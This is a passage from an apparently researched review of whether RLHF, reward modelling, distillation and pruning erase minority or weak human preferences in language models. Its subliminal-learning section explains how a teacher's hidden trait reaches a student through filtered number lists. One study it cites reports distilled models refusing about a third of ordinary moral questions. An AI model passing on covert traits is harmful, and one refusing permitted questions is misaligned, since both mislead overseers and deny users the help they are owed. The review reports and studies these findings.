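| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

A developer who tested the 10:1 model on data with the same mix of users would find it as accurate overall as the 1:1 model, and couldn't tell from that figure that it was less accurate for the minority.

Most of the decline happens between 1:1 and 2:1, as one group becomes the majority. This is a majority-rule threshold, set at half the annotators. There is no reason to expect it to move as the model gets bigger, whereas the water level falls as capacity rises.

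The accuracies below 50% are also evidence against dropping. A reward model with no information about what divides the groups would guess on the pairs they disagree about and be right half the time. At 10:1 the model did worse than guessing, so it had learned the majority's preferences on those pairs and applied them to the minority. Extra capacity might lower accuracy on the minority's preferences further by making the model better at predicting the majority's.

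Chakraborty and colleagues then used such reward models to train language models with RLHF, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B. In all three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate fell from 52–54% when the ratio of majority to minority was 1:1 to 45–46% when it was 10:1, while the majority's win rate barely changed. At 10:1, the minority would apparently have been better off with the original model. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts, so the consistency across the three pairs is more convincing than any one number.

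Groups with opposite preferences are a poor test of the capacity hypothesis, because no single score can satisfy both. The film review experiment, in which the trained model ignored brevity, is a better test, because a review can easily be both positive and short. The minority in that experiment made up 20% of users. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as both the reward model and the model that wrote the reviews.

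Averaging alone doesn't explain why the model ignored brevity, because the pooled data still slightly favor the shorter review. Something else must have weakened the preference further, possibly a reward model with too little capacity to learn such a weak signal. GPT-2 itself could write short, positive reviews, since it did so when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. But that method fits a separate reward model to each group, so its success doesn't rule out a lack of capacity in the single reward model.

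### How the policy step sharpens majorities

An averaged score can keep a fairly good record of a disagreement. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four datasets with several judgments per comparison. Models trained on the actual split of votes gave the two responses closer scores than models trained on only the majority's choice. If 80% of people prefer A, the score gap that fits the split is 1.39, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap back into 80 and 20. The minority preference is therefore not dropped, though it is recorded only in the size of the gap.

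The next step of RLHF can undo this. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which researchers call the reference model. The language model that best balances high scores against this penalty, known as the optimal policy, produces response $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability. Now take two responses, and let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry model sets the score gap to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the formula gives

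$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result as $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$ and also prove it for DPO. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's preferences $p$ to between the 10th and the 100th power. With an 80/20 split and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds go from 4 to 1 to $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one.

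The table shows how often the optimal policy would produce the more popular of two responses if the reference model produced both equally often.

| Share of people who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The formula has no cutoff, so every response that the reference model might produce keeps some probability, and the minority's response becomes steadily rarer as $\beta$ falls. But a response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a few thousand samples, so this smooth decline can look exactly like dropping. We therefore can't tell from the language model's output alone whether the reward model lost the minority's preference or recorded it perfectly.

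When preferences don't conflict, the same exponent should help the minority. In the film review example, the pooled score favors the shorter review by 0.32, which becomes odds of about 25 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Given two otherwise equal reviews, the optimal policy would produce the shorter one 96% of the time. Optimizing the standard objective perfectly would therefore make the reviews shorter, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2's were long. The reward model may never have learned the faint preference for brevity, because of either its capacity or its training. The optimizer may have stopped well short of the best policy. Or longer reviews may have earned higher sentiment scores, since they have room for more praise. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the length and sentiment of the generated reviews. Comparing the reward model's scores for short and long reviews with equal sentiment would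 have shown whether the preference for brevity was lost in the reward model or later.

Slocum and colleagues found signs of sharpening in text with no political or moral content. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then had it write short stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Any slight preference in the data can grow this way, including one for a particular synonym.

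They also point out that exaggerating the majority's choice can help, because some disagreement among annotators comes from mistakes, and exaggeration removes these much as a majority vote would. But the optimizer can't distinguish careless mistakes from principled dissent, because both appear only as a smaller score gap.

### When the reference model decides

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the other factor in the formula, the reference model, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Their main theoretical point is that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

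Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, but the reference model produces B 99 times for every time it produces A. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model chooses A with probability

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 0.04$$

So the response that four people in five prefer appears 4% of the time. Preference collapse therefore need not remove the weakest preferences in the data first. The outcome depends on how common each response was in the reference model, which is a result of that model's earlier training.

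Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would let the majority preference prevail in this example, because the human preference would then outweigh the reference model by about 10,000 to one. But it would also exaggerate every other majority. At $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the population's split only if the reference model is neutral between the two responses. If the reference model never produces a response, the policy won't produce it at any value of $\beta$. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the usual penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with other measures of the same family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the training objective is still biased.

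Their experiments used Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, with human comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset. They generated two responses to each prompt and calculated each model's relative probability of producing the first. The reference models' probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those of the reward models were spread much more evenly.

This shows that reference models are far from neutral between individual texts, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore minority opinions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that response length is responsible, since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, makes a response about a million times less likely. There are also vastly more possible long texts than short ones, so a model could give every particular long answer a tiny probability and still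 quite often produce answers that express the same view.

They also measured the mismatch between each trained model and its reward model, where zero means the two agree on every pair. Standard RLHF produced a mismatch of 2.23 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.16 in the smaller one. If a shortage of capacity caused the mismatch, we would expect the smaller model to have the larger one, but each model had its own reward model, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable. A modified penalty reduced the mismatches to 1.57 and 0.68 without making either model larger.

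The losses these papers explain therefore come from the objective. The loss function averages the preferences of groups that the reward model can't tell apart, and the exponent $1/\beta$ turns the average into a near-certainty, weighted by whatever the reference model already favored. These results all hold for models that can represent any score and any policy, so training a larger model on the same objective would reproduce the same losses more exactly. The exception is GPT-2's neglect of brevity, which the objective alone does not explain.

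### Survey answers after fine-tuning

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how training a model to imitate people from many countries changes the range of its opinions. They used 31 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. Six language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions as each respondent, based on a prompt that described the person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

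The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 24,000 answers from a separate set of 20 respondents per country and tested it again. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The exponent formula doesn't apply because there was no reward model or policy step.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people from different countries (0 to 100) | 18 to 31 | 4 to 10 | 37.9 |
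| Share of answers that match the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

All six models got better at matching individual respondents, but they ended up giving nearly everyone the same answer. The average number of different options they chose per question fell from 2.4 to 1.3, so for most questions they stopped giving the less common answers.

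Some of this comes from Zhang, Xu and Zhang always taking each model's most probable option. A model that correctly gave one answer a 55% chance and another a 45% chance, for every person, would give the first answer every time. Such a model has lost no information about the minority, and sampling from its probabilities would produce the second answer about 45% of the time. The researchers used the same rule before fine-tuning, so the models did change, but they may have become better at guessing the opinions of people whose profiles reveal little about those opinions.

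The fine-tuned models did not always keep the most popular answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents chose "trust somewhat" and 27% chose "do not trust very much", but nearly all the models chose "do not trust very much" every time. On attendance at religious services, most models settled on the answer that 39% of people gave, but one version of Qwen3-4B favored an answer that only 6% gave. An optimal compressor that had to drop something would not favor a less popular answer over a more popular one.

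Zhang, Xu and Zhang report mixed results for the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst, although they describe a decline across all model families. After fine-tuning on all 14 countries, agreement with this group fell in three models and rose in the other three. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 51.5 to 37.6 on a scale of 100. When the training data left out the United States and Australia, agreement fell in all six models, by between 3% and 24%. Choosing the worst-matched group also exaggerates its disadvantage, since some group will always do badly by chance.

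The study's design can't show whether accuracy for a group drops abruptly as the group's share of the data shrinks. Every country contributed the same number of respondents, and the study compared models only before and after a single pass through the data. A test for a threshold would have to vary a group's share and measure the model's accuracy for that group at each step.

*Aligned but Flattened* is unusual in blaming something like capacity. It proposes that fine-tuning can change a model only within a narrow subspace, which forces the model to discard the less prominent cultural information. As evidence, it compares the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons active before fine-tuning were still active afterwards, and most models used a much smaller set than before.

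However, a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons anyway, so the smaller set could be a result of the flattening instead of its cause. The paper states that its analysis is not a rigorous causal test. The answers also contain very little information. Most of the questions had at most four options, so an answer carries about two bits, and 24,000 answers would fit in roughly six kilobytes. Twenty respondents per country, seen once, give the model little evidence of how a poor rural Nigerian differs from a rich urban one. Too little data or training seems at least as likely an explanation as too little capacity.

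### Does a larger reward model keep more?

The direct test would be to train reward models of several sizes on the same mixed preferences and report their accuracy on the minority's comparisons, or on comparisons that people decide by a narrow margin. No published study appears to have done this. Studies that vary reward model size usually report an average, often against a single standard of quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, trains reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, but one larger reward model supplies all the preferences, so there is no minority whose preferences could be dropped.

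Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models across a wider range of sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 15 million comparisons built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Larger models were steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors. On questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, only the larger models improved consistently with more training. On tests of subjective preference, neither size nor more data produced a clear trend.

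The result for verifiable questions resembles a capacity threshold, since a preference for correct answers appears only above a certain size. But a small model may lack the skill to tell which of two solutions is correct, rather than the preference for correct ones. The flat result for subjective tests suggests that increasing size alone doesn't teach a model tastes that the training votes don't reflect. Another possible reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the larger reward models gave less weight to style, while some of the tests favored longer or richer answers. None of the tests separated majority preferences from minority ones.

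Their largest run also shows how easily too little training could be mistaken for too little capacity. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, so a team that had stopped at 12 million would have missed whatever the model learned at that point.

Other studies examine disagreement between people but don't compare reward models of different sizes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters predict annotators' judgments of hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Larger models were better at predicting the majority's label in 87% of settings, but better at matching the split of votes on the most disputed items in only 57%. Greater size can therefore improve predictions of the majority's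 view without equally improving predictions of disagreement. The type of training had a clearer effect. Models trained to reason about problems with a single correct answer beat ordinary RLHF models with the same base at matching these splits in only 18% of comparisons.

Two comparisons of demographic groups found no clear benefit from larger models. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences between groups' average scores in every reward model it tested. The two models with the smallest differences had 8 billion and 340 billion parameters, but they came from different developers and differed in much besides size. A gap in average scores also doesn't necessarily mean that a model fails to predict a group's preferences. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' judgments in content moderation with those of human annotators. On three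 of its four datasets, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters all agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. The results differed between models only in the fourth decimal place, which suggests that the measure depended mostly on the annotators and hardly on the models.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Researchers at Anthropic trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on two kinds of comparison. In one, annotators picked the more helpful response, and in the other they judged responses to harmful requests. The two goals conflicted. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and the reverse was also true.

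The researchers then multiplied the weight of errors on harmlessness by ten, which made helpfulness a much smaller part of the total loss. The smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, compared with 1.5% for the largest. The researchers also varied the shares of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, while keeping the total at 42,000. Again, the larger models were less sensitive to the mixture, and did well on either kind even when it made up only a small share of the data.

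Capacity could help here because the prompt shows which preference applies. A model that can recognize a harmful request can reward caution there and helpfulness elsewhere, and the researchers suggest that their larger models do something like this. But the prompt doesn't show whether an annotator belongs to a hidden minority. A larger model may therefore be better at preserving a value tied to a recognizable kind of conversation, such as tact with the bereaved, but no better at preserving the preferences of people who disagree with the majority on the same prompts.

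The smaller model lost more of the preference that had become weaker, which fits the hypothesis, but the shape of the change fits less well. If there were a threshold, a small model would learn nothing about harmlessness until harmlessness comparisons passed some minimum share of the data, and would then improve quickly. The researchers describe the opposite pattern, with steep changes near the extremes in large models and more gradual ones in small models. That looks more like blurring than dropping, but neither kind of comparison ever made up less than 10% of a mixture that contained both, so a threshold could lie below that. At 10%, the models also had only 4,200 examples of the rarer kind, so the larger ones may have done better because they can learn from less data, not because they had more capacity.

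## Does distillation lose weak preferences first?

The student in distillation is usually smaller than its teacher, so it may run short of capacity. It also learns about human preferences only through the teacher's answers to prompts chosen by a developer, which it is trained to imitate. A preference can reach the student only if it changes the teacher's answers to those prompts. If the teacher has already lost the preference, a student of any size will fail to learn it.

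### One answer or every probability

At each step of an answer, the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token. A developer with access to these probabilities can train the student to match them all. Without that access, the developer has to train the student to reproduce the teacher's text.

Suppose the teacher answers messages about a bereavement with a religious reply 5% of the time and a secular one otherwise. The teacher's full probabilities include that 5% on every prompt. If the developer instead samples one answer per prompt, 95% of the prompts have no religious reply. Even with five answers per prompt, 77% have none.

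Among 10,000 such prompts, about 500 still come with a religious reply, so the data have the right proportions overall. A student that treats similar prompts alike can learn the 5% from them. Sampling adds noise, and an answer that is rare on an unusual kind of prompt may appear too few times to learn. That loss would come from too little data rather than from the student's limited capacity. If the developer always takes the teacher's most probable answer, the religious reply disappears from the data.

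In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, on a GPT-2 teacher's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. These students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's, which Cui and Pei attribute to sampling only one answer per question. Sampling alone should not narrow a student's answers on average, so the students may have partly memorized the answers they saw. The narrowing did not appear in another experiment, where 20 students trained on identical teacher outputs gave answers that varied slightly more than the teacher's.

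Training on more answers per question made the variability of the students' answers follow the teacher's more closely. On Cui and Pei's measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the score rose from 0.07 with one answer per question to 0.11 with three and 0.14 with five. The students' size stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training signal, although five answers also give a student more text to learn from.

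### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When the full probabilities are available, the developer must choose how to measure the mismatch between teacher and student. The usual choice is one of two versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$ and the student gives it with probability $q_j$, the two versions are

$$\text{forward} = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

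Forward KL is infinite if the student never gives an answer that the teacher sometimes gives, but reverse KL barely penalizes this omission. A student that never gives the religious reply, which the teacher gives 5% of the time, and otherwise copies the teacher has a reverse KL of $\log_2(1/0.95)$, or 0.07 bits. Reverse KL heavily penalizes answers that the teacher would almost never give.

A student that can match its teacher exactly brings both versions of the divergence to zero. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show that the two versions also push the student in nearly the same direction once it is close to the teacher. So the choice between them matters only when the student can't match the teacher or starts far from it.

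Suppose one bereaved writer in five mentions going to church. The teacher gives these writers a religious reply 99% of the time and everyone else a religious reply 1% of the time. The student is too small to detect the mention of church, so it has to use the same probability for everyone. Under forward KL, the best probability is the average of the teacher's probabilities, 20.6%. Under reverse KL, the best probability comes from averaging the teacher's log odds instead, which gives 6%. If the teacher's probabilities were 99.9% and 0.1%, forward KL would still give about 20%, but reverse KL would give only 1.6%.

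Both students have lost the information needed to identify which writers want a religious reply. The first gives religious replies to a fifth of all writers, including many who don't want them, while the second almost never gives them. The same shortage of capacity therefore looks like blurring under forward KL and dropping under reverse KL. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL makes the student spread across both peaks, while reverse KL makes it fit one of them closely.

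Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student fully trained with forward KL has higher average entropy than its teacher, so it is less certain about what comes next. The difference in entropy equals the divergence that remains after training. Ordinary pretraining is a special case in which the training text serves as the teacher's samples. The result held closely for OLMo 2 models of several sizes, and the smaller models had higher entropy. On average, small pretrained models therefore err by spreading probability over text that the data would not contain, rather than by concentrating it on the likeliest continuations. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining drops weak preferences, though a model could be too uncertain overall and still miss a particular rare answer.

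Reverse KL usually had the opposite effect. Zucchet and Linderman used mathematics problems to distill each of three Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the teacher or the student had written the training text mattered much less. They used only one size of student, so the experiment doesn't show whether smaller students become narrower.

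According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods increasingly favor reverse KL because it performs better, but the resulting students are often more confident than their teachers. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) shows a possible drawback. Distillation on the students' own text made them better at solving competition mathematics problems on the first try, but when given 16 tries at each problem from the 2025 AIME, a US competition, one student solved 65.7%, compared with 73.3% for its teacher. The students may have lost alternative approaches that the teacher sometimes uses, but some of the problems may also have been too hard for a smaller model.

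### Losses behind a good average

A developer who checks only a student's overall score would probably miss such losses. If a norm matters in 1% of test prompts, a student that ignores it completely loses at most one percentage point. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers too often treat a matching score as proof that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities. Wang describes distillation as a "lossy projection" that preserves what the developer measures or trains on and may lose the rest, including rare answers and the variety of human views. This position paper collects other researchers' findings and doesn't predict which abilities a student will lose first.

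In an early demonstration from image recognition, *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared each distilled student with a network of the same size trained only on the correct labels. The table shows how much distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points, for networks with different numbers of layers.

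| Student's layers | Teacher's layers | Ten worst classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |

Accuracy on the worst classes fell in every teacher-student pairing, even where the average rose. A lack of capacity can't explain this, because a network the same size as the student did better on those classes when it learned from the labels. An 18-layer student lost 3.80 points with a teacher of the same size but only 1.00 with a 50-layer teacher, so the teacher affected the loss even when the student's size was fixed.

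Lukasik and colleagues trace the problem to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong, because the student copied its mistakes. They also tested whether rare classes suffer most, using datasets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Rarity alone did not predict which classes lost accuracy. With 100 classes, distillation raised average accuracy by 2.17 points but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.46. With ten classes and the same imbalance, it raised accuracy on the worst class by 4.40 points.

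*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared language models distilled from a stronger reasoning model with matched models that developers had trained to follow instructions.

| | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.46% | 13.77% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
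| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |

Toxicity stayed close to the baseline, while stereotyping doubled and refusals to answer ordinary moral questions rose about sixtyfold. Protection of personal data improved. The losses were therefore selective, but nobody has measured how strongly the distillation data expressed each of these values, so we can't confirm that the weakest were lost first.

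The distilled models could still refuse but had become worse at telling when refusing was appropriate, so the rise in refusals does not look like dropping. Their accuracy on moral questions also fell, from 59% to 52%. A student trained with forward KL would behave similarly if it lacked the capacity to tell which prompts call for refusal, just as the student in the bereavement example offers religious replies to everyone.

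But the comparison doesn't isolate capacity. An instruction-tuned model of the same size refused hardly any of these questions, so a model of that size can learn the distinction. The distilled models also had to learn long chains of reasoning, which may have competed for the same capacity, and their training data may have contained too few examples of when to refuse. Kini and colleagues did not compare the distilled models with their teachers, so the models may also have copied the stereotypes and excess caution from them.

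### Values in data that never mentions them

Weak preferences look vulnerable in distillation so far, but other experiments have found preferences surviving distillation on data that appears to contain no trace of them. In an early example, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), Ojha, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with randomly altered colors, so that it learned to ignore color, and then distilled it into a smaller network using only ordinary pictures. The teacher gave a picture and its recolored copy the same label 92.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the distilled student and 71.3% for an ordinary network of the student's size. The student gained about half of the teacher's advantage without seeing a recolored picture, so distillation weakened the trait but did not remove it.

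In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with human opinions. They used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these answers in various proportions to make pairs of teachers that leaned toward opposite groups. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets: WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Answering these questions doesn't require a political or religious opinion.

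The researchers trained smaller students on the answers and gave them the survey. Among each student's answers that matched one group's majority or the other's, they measured the share that matched the first group's. The student of the teacher that leaned toward the first group had the higher share for party, education and religion, across all three datasets and all three students, and on survey questions absent from the teachers' opinion training.

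It is puzzling that answers to mathematics problems could carry a political leaning. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is the most extreme version of this puzzle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A developer instructs a teacher model to love cats and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any output that isn't entirely numbers in the right format. A second copy of the original model then trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, this copy is sometimes much more likely to name the cat.

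The usual explanation is that a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a preference for cats changes the teacher's internal state in a way that slightly changes how often it writes each number. The student and teacher start from the same weights, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also tends to make its preferences more like the teacher's.

### How a faint signal adds up

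A tiny change in each number can be detected if it is consistent, because evidence of it accumulates across a large dataset while random variation averages out. Suppose a teacher's preference raises the frequency of some digit from 10% to 10.5%. Each digit provides on average only about 0.0002 bits of evidence for this change, which is the KL divergence between the two frequencies. But 100,000 digits provide about 20 bits, enough to favor the correct explanation by roughly a million to one.

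Counting how often texts mention a value, as *Value Imprint* did, would give the preference for cats a signal strength of zero in the number lists. A better measure would compare the outputs of two teachers that differ only in the value and add up the differences over all the training data. This would also count indirect traces, such as a tone of voice or a slight preference for certain words.

However, a signal spread over all the data can still be weak. The loss depends on the square of the effect, so an effect one-twentieth as large in every example contributes only as much as a full-sized effect in one example in 400. An optimal compressor short of capacity could still drop the weak signal in favor of a stronger one. A faint signal survives unusually easily in number lists, because random numbers contain little else to learn.

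Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to them. They varied the addition's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. This is close to varying capacity directly. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves when asked about animals. Before training, they did so 8.9% of the time.

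| LoRA rank | Responses mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

At low ranks the preference did not transfer to the student, which fits a minimum capacity for learning it. But the preference weakened at high ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The proposed explanation is that a student at a middling rank matches the teacher's numbers by a shortcut that also changes which animals it prefers. With more freedom, the student can apparently match the numbers without picking up the preference. In this range, students with limited capacity acquired an incidental trait that less restricted students did not, which is the opposite of what reverse water-filling would suggest.

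At rank 32, removing the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training data cut the wolf preference from 50.4% to 12.9%. Testing a student in a context that differs from training could therefore make a value it has learned look missing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences passed to Pythia-160M, a small open model, even when they trained all its weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary. To test what carried the signal, they replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must have carried more of the signal in OLMo.

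Most students in distillation start from a different model than their teacher, and the effect is much weaker in that case. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student started as the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. Between Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, it happened in 18% of runs, with a median increase of 1.9 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preferences transfer more readily between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of topics. That may be why Liu and colleagues found consistent transfer even between different model families.

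Training on full probabilities can reveal a preference more directly. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text, removed passages that mentioned the teacher's favorite animal, and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Words related to that animal were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for an untrained copy. The students could learn from these probabilities even though the words never appeared in the text. Removing the names of ten animals from the loss greatly reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

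### Changing the signal and changing the student

If students lose fine distinctions because of their own small size, a more detailed signal should not help them much. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, tested such a signal with Preference-Aligned Distillation. The student writes several responses to a prompt, and the teacher scores each one, mainly by the probability it assigns to the text. One version trains the student on a single ranking based on the scores. The other calculates a probability for every possible ranking and trains the student to match those probabilities, which distinguish a near tie from a clear preference in a way a single ranking cannot.

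Gu and colleagues compared the two versions on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a fixed set of alternatives, adjusted for answer length.

| | Student before | Student, one ranking | Student, all probabilities | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion to 2 billion parameters | 39.51% | 46.13% | 49.62% | 55.27% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion to 3 billion parameters | 27.82% | 32.71% | 33.61% | 37.01% |

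The richer signal closed 64% of the gap between student and teacher for Gemma, compared with 42% for the single ranking. For Llama, the figures were 63% and 53%. So part of the gap left by the single ranking came from missing information rather than limited capacity. But the test measures average quality, so it doesn't show whether the students kept preferences that few people hold. They may have improved mainly on distinctions that matter to most people. The probabilities also represent the teacher's confidence, which may not match how many people prefer each response.

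*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) is the study that varied student size most systematically. Debiasing here means teaching a model not to rely on shortcuts, such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it. A shortcut works on most examples, so the rule that handles the exceptions is a weak component of the training signal. Cheng and colleagues trained language and image models of several sizes, using standard training and eight debiasing methods. They also distilled larger models into smaller ones, and tested all of the models on cases where the shortcuts fail.

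The smallest students lost the most resistance to shortcuts, and students kept more of it when their teacher was close to their own size. A larger teacher did not reliably help. Under standard training, switching the smallest students to a larger teacher widened the gap between ordinary and difficult cases from 6.5 to 8.1 points. This roughly fits the capacity hypothesis, under which a small student keeps the common rule and loses more of the exceptions.

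Cheng and colleagues found, however, that students did about as well on the difficult cases with a teacher as without one, usually within one point. The weakness therefore seems to come from the small models themselves, with distillation adding little. The pattern also varied with the debiasing method and the type of shortcut, and smaller students sometimes beat larger ones. They did not vary how common the exceptions were, so the results can't show whether students drop exceptions that are rarer than some threshold.

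The other studies provide less evidence about the effect of size. Liu and colleagues used students with 1, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but each came from a different model family. Transfer was weakest in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, not the smallest, so differences between families probably mattered more than size. Tang and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but these also had different starting weights, which weaken transfer even between models of the same size. Cui and Pei used one size of student, and Gu and colleagues used one size per model family, so their improvements show the effect of the training signal but not how much a larger student would have kept.

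An experimenter could separate the effects of capacity and the training signal by giving one teacher several preferences of different, measured strengths and distilling it into students of several sizes from the same family. Each student would learn from the teacher's full probabilities under forward KL, with enough data and training that more of either made no difference. If capacity causes dropping, the smallest students should lose the most preferences, starting with the weakest, and larger students should keep progressively weaker ones. Repeating the experiment with reverse KL, and then with one sampled answer per prompt, would show how much of the dropping comes from the training signal.

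## Do pruning and quantization remove rare behaviour first?

A distilled student has to learn everything again, so it can lose a preference because of its teacher, its training text or its own size. Pruning and quantization leave fewer possible causes because they shrink a finished model without changing the data, labels or objective used to train it. The model had already learned any behaviour that disappears, so these methods are the most direct way to test what a loss of capacity does.

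Pruning and quantization studies test only part of the hypothesis, because a network shrunk after training can't adapt to limited capacity the way a network trained at a small size can. What the shrunken network loses depends largely on the rule that the pruning or quantization algorithm follows.

### How to shrink a trained network

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. A developer can remove 90% of the weights in one step, or remove a few at a time and train in between so that the remaining weights adjust.

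Activation-aware pruning also considers how strong the signals are that reach each weight. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, describe Wanda, a widely used method for language models. It runs a sample of text through the model and measures the total size of the signals at each input $j$ of a layer, written $\|X_j\|$. The weight from input $j$ to output $i$ then gets the score

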